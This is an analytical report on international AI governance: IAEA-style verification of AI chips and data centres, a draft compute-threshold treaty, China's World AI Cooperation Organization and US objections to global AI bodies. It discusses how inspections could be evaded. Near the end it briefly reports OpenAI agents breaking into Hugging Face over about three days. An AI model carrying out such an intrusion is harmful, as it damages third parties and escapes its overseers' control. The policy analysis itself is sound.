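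A panel can still judge evidence that is already public, and some of that work would be useful to the US-China Dialogue. It could propose a definition of an AI incident or explain what a given safety test can and can't establish. The UN panel could publish either as a brief without waiting for its annual report. Its examples of future subjects include the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not loss of control or AI-enabled hacking.

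During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union shared sensitive data through the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which the General Assembly set up in 1955 with both countries as members. Governments supply the committee with data and comment on drafts but do not approve its reports. Its early work on radioactive fallout helped prepare for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Pouget and colleagues think this model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is more stable and the committee avoids economic questions. The two fields also differ in who holds the evidence. The American and Soviet governments ran the nuclear tests themselves, and other countries could check for fallout in their own rain and milk.

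## What could an agency modelled on the IAEA do?

An agency modelled on the IAEA could start registering AI chips and inspecting large data centres fairly soon, but it could not yet reliably check what the chips are doing. Engineers still have to build or test most of the tools needed to do so. The IAEA model also fits the United States and China badly. The IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, while an AI agency would mainly have to inspect the two leading powers.

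### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA's Statute, in force since July 1957, requires the agency to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to make sure that countries do not use its help for military purposes. At first, inspectors checked only particular reactors and shipments. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

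The core of safeguards is a stocktake. Plant operators record how much material they receive and ship, and inspectors compare the records with what they can count, weigh and measure. They call the difference "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

The result is rarely exactly zero, since every measurement has some error. To decide which gaps matter, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within about a month, so that other governments have time to act.

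This method is weakest at large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and install cameras, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

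Accounts and cameras cover only what a country has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. The agency still depends on outside help. It has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than its own work, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

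If a country breaks the rules, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. This may achieve little, as the case of North Korea shows. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and American satellite pictures pointed to hidden waste sites. North Korea refused to let inspectors see the sites. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, and the Council urged it to cooperate, with China abstaining. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

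Referral to the Security Council would be even weaker for AI. The United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the Council could not punish either of them for breaking an AI agreement. An agency's finding that one of them had broken it would matter mainly because the other could then suspend its own compliance.

### The Baruch Plan

The first proposal for an international nuclear authority was much more ambitious than the IAEA. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to a new UN commission. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a weapon, starting with uranium mining, and license and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

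The Soviet Union wanted a ban on nuclear weapons and the destruction of existing ones before any system of control. It also refused to give up its veto. Under Baruch's timetable, Soviet leaders would have had to open their territory to inspectors and abandon their own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. The commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

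An AI agreement would raise the same problem of timing. If the United States and China stopped training larger models on the same day, China might think the Americans had made their lead permanent. If inspections came first, the Americans might fear inspectors would help China close the gap. Baruch's plan asked the country that was behind to take the first risk, but a workable AI agreement would probably require both countries to take small risks at the same time.

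### How the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They do not have to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. Each instead voluntarily offers a list of civilian facilities, from which the IAEA chooses a few to inspect. The agency does not count their warheads or check whether they are making more.

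IAEA inspectors have the most access in non-nuclear-weapon states such as Japan and Germany, and the least in the nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, where most frontier AI companies work. This weakens a common argument for an AI agency. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, argues that the UN has concentrated on how people use AI and has almost no presence where companies produce it. The British and American governments test frontier models through voluntary agreements with the developers, and he asks why the other 191 countries should not have the same assurance. He wants the UN to put technical staff inside the AI industry, as it did with the nuclear industry in 1957.

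Soviet-American arms control is a closer precedent because each side limited itself and inspected the other. Under their first strategic arms agreements, in 1972, the two governments checked compliance using satellites and other intelligence, and promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring. They first allowed regular on-site inspection of missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which led to the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles. Each country also stationed inspectors outside a former missile plant in the other for up to 13 years. The inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and in some cases X-ray them, but they could not go inside the plant.

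The 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons added hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The two sides also exchanged the locations of their weapons and nearly all the data that missiles transmitted during test flights. Data centres are harder to inspect than missile plants, because inspectors can't tell what the chips are computing by weighing lorries at the gate. Data centres are also usually private property, and most of their work is harmless.

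The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better precedent for inspecting private industry. It covers the United States and China on equal terms, and international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants in both countries. However, those inspectors can look for particular substances, whereas no laboratory test can show whether a chip was used to train a dangerous model last month.

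The choice of inspector affects what an agency can find out. Baker and colleagues explain that a country may be more willing to trust a neutral body not to steal secrets or sabotage equipment, but such a body takes longer to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a great power. They suggest a compromise in which a national inspection office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. It would make sense for the United States and China to inspect each other directly and have a small neutral staff keep the records. But direct inspections can end quickly when relations worsen. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, stopped in 2020 and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

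### Proposals for an AI agency

OpenAI gave the idea much of its early publicity. In May 2023 three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. They proposed that, above a certain level of capability or computing power, an international authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether companies met safety standards and restrict how they released models. It would leave other questions, such as what an AI system may say, to individual countries.

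In 2024 Altman compared the proposed agency's job to the safety testing of aircraft, and at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 he again said the world might need an equivalent of the IAEA. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea in 2023, as Miotti and Wasil (2023) note in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. In these statements, neither Altman nor Guterres explained who would inspect American and Chinese companies, or what would happen if either government refused.

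The certification scheme proposed by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and their co-authors, also in 2023, would need far fewer inspectors because each country would police its own companies. Members could impose trade barriers on countries whose rules fall short and withhold specialised chips from them. Aviation shows that this kind of pressure can work. When American regulators downgraded Mexico's aviation authority in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until Mexico corrected the problems two years later.

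Certification would do little about the most worrying projects. An auditor who reads a country's laws and interviews its regulators learns whether the government supervises its companies, which is useful if a company is careless, but learns little about a project the government wants to hide. The scheme also excludes military AI.

A joint laboratory would be easier to check than the other two arrangements. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates agreements to pool resources as verifiable today, because members of a shared institution normally see enough of its work to know whether anyone is misusing what they contributed. It mentions the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France and West Germany shared control of two industries essential to war. But members would see only the laboratory, so they would still need chip registers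 or inspectors to find out whether one of them was building a more powerful model elsewhere.

### A draft treaty with compute thresholds

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, have drafted an unusually specific treaty. They want governments to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence until people know how to control it, which they think could take decades. The draft defines limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs.

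- A company could not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need permission and would have to show inspectors its code and data.
- Below 10²² FLOP, it could train freely.
- It could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

The highest limit is low by current standards. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, and developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Companies could keep running their existing models, but they could not build better ones in the usual way.

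Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would have to be in a registered facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues calculate that an efficient user could reach 10²² FLOP with 16 chips in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to register their chips. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

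The draft's institutions are modelled more on the Cold War treaties than on the IAEA. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body would manage the limits and could tighten them in an emergency for up to 30 days without the Council's approval. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each medium-sized training run in person. This would give each government strong protection against cheating, but it would also let either government block nearly all significant training in the other country. Companies in both countries would strongly oppose this arrangement.

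Inspections in Taiwan would be awkward for Beijing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, so inspectors could not track new AI chips without visiting its factories. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of the IAEA, which inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT. China would have to accept a similar arrangement for chips without treating it as recognition of Taiwan as a state.

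Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would have serious drawbacks: the United States would give up its lead, the world would lose some benefits of better AI, and inspections might leak secrets. They also accept that no government is ready to sign it, and outline a version that starts with transparency and builds up in stages. A weaker agreement would have much the same need for registers, inspectors and a way to change the limits, so the draft is useful even to readers who doubt that superintelligence is close.

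### What inspectors could check

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests that nuclear safeguards can guide the design of AI verification. The nuclear stocktake, which checks that all the plutonium is present, has a fairly direct equivalent in which inspectors would check whether they can explain how a country has used all its computing power.

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research organisation RAND, divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a company did the computing it reported, and that this work followed the rules. They also have to rule out unreported work on known chips, and the existence of hidden chips. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so an agreement with excellent tests for models but no search for secret data centres would offer little assurance.

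*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification. One relies on security features inside AI chips. Two rely on separate devices, which either copy the data passing between chips or measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. Each layer could in principle detect cheating by itself, so an agreement that used several could still detect it if one failed.

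| Tool | What it could reveal | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns large groups of chips, and where they are | Feasible with current sales records and serial numbers, but no international register exists |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the registered chips are there | Feasible now for known sites |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether a company trained a model as it says | Researchers have published methods, but a skilled cheat may fool them |
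| Sensors for power use and heat | Whether chips did more work than the company reported | Basic sensors are common, but the analysis needed for verification is unfinished |
| Devices that copy data between chips | Which programs the chips ran | The most thorough versions need redesigned hardware |
| Security features inside chips | Which code, data and model a chip used | Early versions are on sale, but a government could probably defeat them |
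| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation that several people know about | Ready to use, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and false reports | In use now, with uncertain results |

To check a training run, inspectors could ask the company to save copies of the model at regular intervals. They would pick a stretch of the run at random, repeat it on computers they trust and see whether the result roughly matched the next saved copy. They could then compare the total computation the company had reported with an estimate based on its chips' power use, since a large gap would suggest a secret project.

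As with plutonium, small percentage errors matter at a large site. Suppose a data centre can do 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Inspectors who accounted for 99% of its work would still miss 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to reach the highest limit in MIRI's draft. Baker and colleagues expect sensors to be most useful where a fairly large margin of error is acceptable. Sensors are therefore better suited to finding another frontier-scale training run than to enforcing a strict ban.

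The other difficulty is protecting secrets, since an inspector who copied a company's model weights could do more damage than a violation would. Baker and colleagues propose a small, jointly guarded computing centre. The inspectors would own the computers and run the tests, while the inspected country would control the building and everything that left it. Ideally, only a yes or no result would leave. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried something similar on a small scale with Anthropic, using chip security features to run confidential safety tests.

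Those features are far from able to withstand an attack by a government. Graduate students and other researchers with small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies, and firms found 55 flaws in two chipmakers' systems in 2024. A manufacturer can't easily correct a fault in a chip it has already sold. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. The United States and China would also have to trust the features in each other's chips.

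Informers are easier to use at short notice. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for an early version of Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many potential informers. But a government could restrict the work to a small group of loyal staff, and employees in either country would take serious risks by reporting a state secret to foreigners. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will need to know about a violation.

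Estimates of when verification tools will be ready differ somewhat. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread a training run over many small sites. They expected verification of AI in weapons to be limited even after five years of such effort. Baker and colleagues think most technical problems have plausible solutions, but warn that people could get round the verification devices until researchers have made substantial progress.

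Scher and colleagues would station inspectors in data centres from the beginning and switch off any chips that nobody could check. Chip features that could make this less intrusive would take two to five years to develop, by an estimate they cite, but in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress in the year since that estimate was published. Funding has also been modest. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main technical approaches. The five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues had in mind have probably not begun.

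### Why a fixed compute threshold weakens

An agency would need to decide how many chips are cause for concern, much as the IAEA did with plutonium. One possible limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure California's Senate Bill 53 uses to define a frontier model. An H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second at a common level of precision. Training runs typically use only part of this capacity, and 40%, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, is a reasonable assumption.

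Each chip can do about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ useful operations in a day of 86,400 seconds. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would therefore take one chip about 2.9 million days, or 29,000 chips about 100 days. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 of these chips, so a project of this size would be hard to hide.

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the amount needed has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continues, the number of chips needed to match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP will shrink quickly.

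| Years from now | H100s needed for 100 days | Approximate cost of the chips | Limit needed to catch the same capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | $870 million | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 | 9,600 | $290 million | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2 | 3,200 | $96 million | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 4 | 360 | $11 million | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 | 40 | $1.2 million | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP |

After two years, a developer could match the original model with a ninth of the chips and stay far below a limit of 10²⁶. After four years, the project would fit in a small building. Scher and colleagues expect searches to become difficult below about 100 chips, a number the table reaches between the fifth and sixth years. After just under seven years, 16 chips would be enough, and even MIRI's draft would leave them unmonitored unless the technical body had tightened its rules.

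These figures are rough, because progress could slow or a single discovery could speed it up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Newer chips are also faster than the H100, so a developer would need fewer of them from the start. But no plausible correction would remove the problem. The IAEA has used 8 kg as the significant quantity of plutonium for decades. An equivalent change would reduce it to less than 1 kg in two years.

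Lowering the limit regularly would help for a time. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, for example, would have governments review the limit in Geneva at least once a year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, finds support for using compute as a first filter to help inspectors identify models that may be dangerous. But each reduction would bring more chips and more harmless projects under inspection, so the agency would need more staff every year to provide the same assurance.

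Baker and colleagues conclude that an agreement probably can't hold back a capability forever. They would have inspectors focus on the newest models, so that governments can understand what these models do and prepare defences before everyone has them. On this view, the agency would succeed if, for example, it delayed a model that can attack hospitals until hospitals had fixed their software.

Scher and colleagues reject this because they think nobody could prepare a defence against superintelligence. They would instead slow improvements in training methods by restricting the research behind them, and allow larger permitted runs to use only techniques on an approved list. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and would check on them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Restricting research makes sense given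 their view of the danger, but it is the weakest part of the draft in practice, because a new training method can be a few pages of mathematics, which is much easier to hide than a data centre.

### Software and fissile material

A country that wants a second bomb has to produce more plutonium or enriched uranium, usually in large and expensive plants, whereas copying an AI model costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive that an employee could carry in a pocket. The original stays where it was, so a stocktake would not reveal the theft. Unlike plutonium, a stolen file also gives off no radiation that instruments could detect.

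Publishing weights makes the difference even greater, because nobody can recall them. For released models, MIRI's draft would therefore only prevent companies from training them much further. So an agency could do more about future models than about existing ones, and each new open-weight release would reduce what it could control.

In October 2026 the Russian researcher Vadim Kozyulin told Lenta.ru that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. This is a good objection to an agency that tracks models, but a weaker one to an agency that tracks chips, which can't be copied like software and depend on a few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. China has begun to build its own supply chain, so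 supply may not stay this concentrated.

AI chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself. Both are valuable, traceable equipment that a country needs to make something dangerous. But a country can also use chips for years to run a model it has trained or stolen. A limit on training would not prevent this, so an agency would also need rules for how companies test and run their most powerful models.

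Even with such rules, an agency would miss some serious incidents. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked for about three days, and running a few hundred agents for that long probably takes far less computing power than such a project. Inspectors might have known about the model's training and safety tests, but they would have learned of the break-in from Hugging Face rather than from their own checks.

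## Is the World AI Cooperation Organization a body on frontier risk?

WAICO is not a body on frontier risk in its present form, although its founding agreement leaves room for some safety work. The agreement makes addressing AI risks one of four purposes, but most of the organisation's functions concern spreading technology and aligning rules. By late November 2026, 38 countries had signed the agreement, and China and Russia had approved it. China is the only known signatory with companies near the frontier of AI.

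### From Li Qiang's proposal to 38 signatures

Li Qiang proposed the organisation in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, alongside the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* describes an early offer of training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. Xi took up the proposal at the APEC summit in South Korea that November. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), he hoped it would provide "public goods" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

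President Vladimir Putin of Russia backed the plan in talks with Xi in February 2026, the Russian news agency Interfax reported. But no country formally announced that it would join until 16 July, when 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement. The next day Xi opened a conference attended by official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many governments therefore attended but did not sign.

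Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. On 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said there were 38 founding members, according to the business news outlet Yicai. Public accounts identify at least 26 of them.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
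|---|---|---|
| East and Southeast Asia | China, Indonesia, Laos | Brunei, Vietnam |
| Central and South Asia | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | |
| Middle East | Qatar | Iran |
| Africa | Egypt, Kenya, South Africa | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

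The names come from several sources, including the Kazakh news agency Kazinform, the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a group of communications authorities from mostly former Soviet countries. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counts ten African and 12 Asian countries at the first signing, apparently excluding China. By that count, the missing names are those of seven African countries, four Asian countries and one country that signed later.

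The agreement takes effect only after three ratifications, so signing did not make these countries members. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Russian state broadcaster Vesti reports that by 18 November the Russian government had accepted it and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China. The Russian business site Klerk.ru first says that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but later gives that date for the Russian decree accepting it. The later statement is more plausible because no third approval is publicly known, so the agreement was probably not yet in force in late November.

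### What the agreement provides

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has written a commentary on the agreement's main articles. The table follows his account and adds how each provision relates to frontier risk.

| Subject | Provision | Relevance to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes (Article 2) | Make human-centred AI available to all; expand cooperation without discrimination; narrow the AI divide; address risks together and promote safe, ethical AI | The last purpose covers it, in general terms |
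| Functions (Article 3) | Match supply with demand; build capacity; align strategies, rules and standards; support joint science and open-source work; promote global governance in line with the UN process; work with other organisations | Common standards could include safety tests |
| Scope (Article 3) | Civilian AI only | Leaves out weapons and military decisions |
| Organs (Articles 5 and 6) | A Council that takes decisions, a Secretariat, and any subsidiary bodies the Council creates | The Council could set up a safety committee |
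| Finance (Article 9) | Members' contributions, donations and income from projects | Safety work would need a share of the budget |
| Membership (Article 10) | Open to all states, with the Council approving applications | Sets no safety conditions for joining |
| Withdrawal (Article 17) | Written notice of at least one year | A member could leave if the rules became too demanding |

The clause on risk could cover anything from a biased hiring program to an AI system that escapes human control. None of the functions Magliveras lists would let WAICO inspect data centres, evaluate models or require governments and companies to report incidents. He also describes no capability threshold and no penalty for a member that ignores a common standard. The IAEA, by contrast, had safeguards in its founding Statute.

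Some of WAICO's work could add to frontier risk. The agreement encourages members to build an open-source ecosystem, which would help countries that can't afford to develop their own models but would also increase the number of models that can't be withdrawn after release. The agreement would allow members to write common tests for models before release, but it does not require them to.

WAICO is firmly limited to civilian AI. The Kazakh news site Zakon.kz, in its summary of the draft, also says "exclusively" civilian purposes. WAICO could still work on AI-enabled crime or accidents in civilian laboratories.

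Members will pay annual contributions based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, which has ten classes and an additional one for the least developed members. The Council may also consider members' level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. An AI developer could therefore help fund the body that aligns standards for its products. The condition is sensible, but the Council would have to decide for itself when a donation had become a conflict of interest.

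### How many votes carry a decision

A plenary session of the Council requires at least two-thirds of all members to be present. The Council tries to decide by consensus, but if every effort to reach it fails, a two-thirds majority of members "present and voting" is enough.

With 29 members, a two-thirds quorum is 20. Two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a decision needs 14 votes if all 20 members vote. Magliveras gives the number as 13, which would be enough if one of the 20 abstained and the Council followed the UN General Assembly's practice of not counting abstentions as votes. The table assumes that nobody abstains.

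| Members | Quorum | Votes needed when only a quorum attends | Votes needed when all attend | Votes that can block a decision when all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras worries most about the period just after the agreement takes effect, when WAICO might have only three members. Two of them could then hold a session, and he warns that a single vote could pass a decision. This could happen only if the other member abstained and the rules did not count the abstention. If one voted for and the other against, the proposal would fail with only half the votes.

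His broader concern is reasonable. The Council still has to adopt financial regulations and, presumably, rules of procedure. If China, Russia and one other country were the only members at its first session, they could settle many of these rules before the other founders had ratified. The three could avoid this by adopting temporary rules and reviewing them once most signatories had joined.

No country has a veto in the voting procedure Magliveras describes, so the other members could outvote China. They may rarely want to, since China proposed the organisation, will host it and will probably pay a large share of its early costs. The voting rule matters more if China wants safety rules that poorer members consider expensive, because 13 of 38 members could block those rules.

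### Technology and training for poorer countries

WAICO looks most like a development organisation. At the Shanghai conference, Xi called its creation a major move to answer the call of the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). 吳's *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told his Pakistani counterpart that the aim was to build consensus, promote practical cooperation and strengthen countries' capacity, so that the world avoids an "intelligence divide". In November, the foreign ministry's spokesman said that WAICO, once running, would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, according to Yicai.

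A function that matches supply with demand would also suit Kazakhstan and Russia, given their reasons for joining. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, compared AI with electricity and the internet, and said countries were competing for talent, computing power, data and a say in international rules. Kazinform adds that the Kazakh government hopes to exchange expertise, attract investment and develop technology jointly. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Interfax that Russia hopes to learn from other countries and sell more of its AI abroad.

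"Development" here does not mean charity. Qatar is rich, Russia wants customers, and Chinese companies would gain if other members adopted standards that suited their products. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said China had been making inroads in Southeast Asia through capacity-building and presented itself as speaking up for countries left behind. Still, a health ministry that gets a useful model and trained staff benefits even if the supplier does too.

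### A way to influence UN rules

WAICO is also supposed to promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN process. The news site Rambler reports that Russia's foreign ministry wants WAICO to treat the UN as the central forum and assist negotiations there. If members agreed on a position in Shanghai, they could present it together at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in 2027. Basu has suggested that China will use WAICO to influence UN discussions. The agreement would not prevent this, and some of its wording would support it.

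In November 2026, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The draft calls for wider access to AI and opposes its monopolisation by a few companies and states. According to the Russian technology site CNews, it excludes military uses. The full Assembly will consider the draft in December.

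Even if all 38 signatories of the WAICO agreement had voted for the draft, they would have cast less than half of the votes in favour. They make up about a fifth of the UN's members, so they would need many allies to pass even a non-binding resolution. WAICO is therefore more likely to gain influence by drafting standards that other countries find convenient to copy.

Magliveras expects more of WAICO, asking how the UN could ignore its work if the UN Scientific Panel had to draft a legal instrument on AI. But the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so governments would first have to give it a new mandate. WAICO could contribute to the Global Dialogue sooner.

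UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave WAICO valuable support by attending the signing. According to KBC, he called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and added that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". That is a fair argument, since most countries have no influence over the companies whose models they use, but it also implies that WAICO needs more members than it has so far attracted. Guterres was endorsing wider participation, and his presence did not make WAICO a UN agency or give it authority over anyone's models.

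### Could WAICO take on safety work later?

The Council could create a subsidiary body on safety without changing the agreement, and use it to compare members' rules and recommend tests for civilian models. Many members will probably use Chinese open-weight models and have few specialists able to test them. A shared team of testers could check those models for hacking ability or weak safeguards and advise governments before they put a model in a hospital or power company. This testing would address frontier risk and would require only published models.

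An inspectorate would be a much larger step. A two-thirds vote could create a committee, but nothing in Magliveras's account suggests that the vote could give it access to a company's records. Members would probably need another agreement for that, much as the IAEA needed the NPT to inspect more widely. Almost all the frontier developers inspected under WAICO would also be Chinese, and Beijing would have little reason to accept inspections while American companies remained outside.

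No member of the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies is known to have signed. Magliveras thinks some countries will never join, and gives the EU's existing AI law as one reason. The law is a weaker reason than he suggests, because a government can have its own law and still belong to an organisation that shares training and standards. Distrust of a body that China founded, and that Russia helped to found, is probably at least as important. Western governments would also gain little from the technology on offer.

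Their absence does not make WAICO an anti-Western bloc. Kazpravda's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026) reports that Madiyev signed the AI Opportunity Partnership for Kazakhstan in Washington in June. He signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution shaping the future of AI. Smaller countries have good reason to take help from both sides, which may give them some influence over what WAICO does.

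Once the agreement is in force, the Council's first budget and work programme will be better evidence of its intentions than the general clause on risk. Money for a testing team, or a common form for reporting AI incidents, would suggest that members want more than training and technology. So would a Chinese offer to let that team examine an unreleased model. China could make this offer without waiting for the United States to join, and doing so would be a more serious concession than any China has made in a joint statement.

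## What stands in the way of a body that both powers join?

The most immediate obstacle is that the Trump administration rejects any international body with authority over AI. China supports a new institution in principle but has not offered to let foreign inspectors check its companies. Even if both governments changed their minds, each would fear that the other was still racing in secret. American limits on China's access to chips add to the distrust.

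### What Washington rejects and what it might accept

American officials object mainly to giving up authority. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told the UN that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive".

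In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that policies focused on speculative risks protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He also warned against repeating the history of nuclear power, which he thinks the world left unused for decades. That comparison is a weak argument against creating an agency like the IAEA, because the IAEA promotes nuclear power. High costs and a few serious accidents did far more than inspections to hold the industry back.

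Trump has opposed global bodies as firmly but has been more flexible about China. In September 2026 he told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November he said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and again opposed globalist regulation. The same day he told Fox News that he and Xi would work together on moderate rules, according to *Trump*, a Reuters report by Shakil, Martinez and Rozen (2026).

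The two statements are compatible if Trump means that each country should write its own rules after talking to the other. But Frudd reports that Trump also told Fox he would not accept rules that "destroy trillions of dollars of value". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of the meeting records Trump calling for cooperation but describes no safety mechanism.

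In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies", but he saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyber threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). He said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed.

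### What Beijing wants

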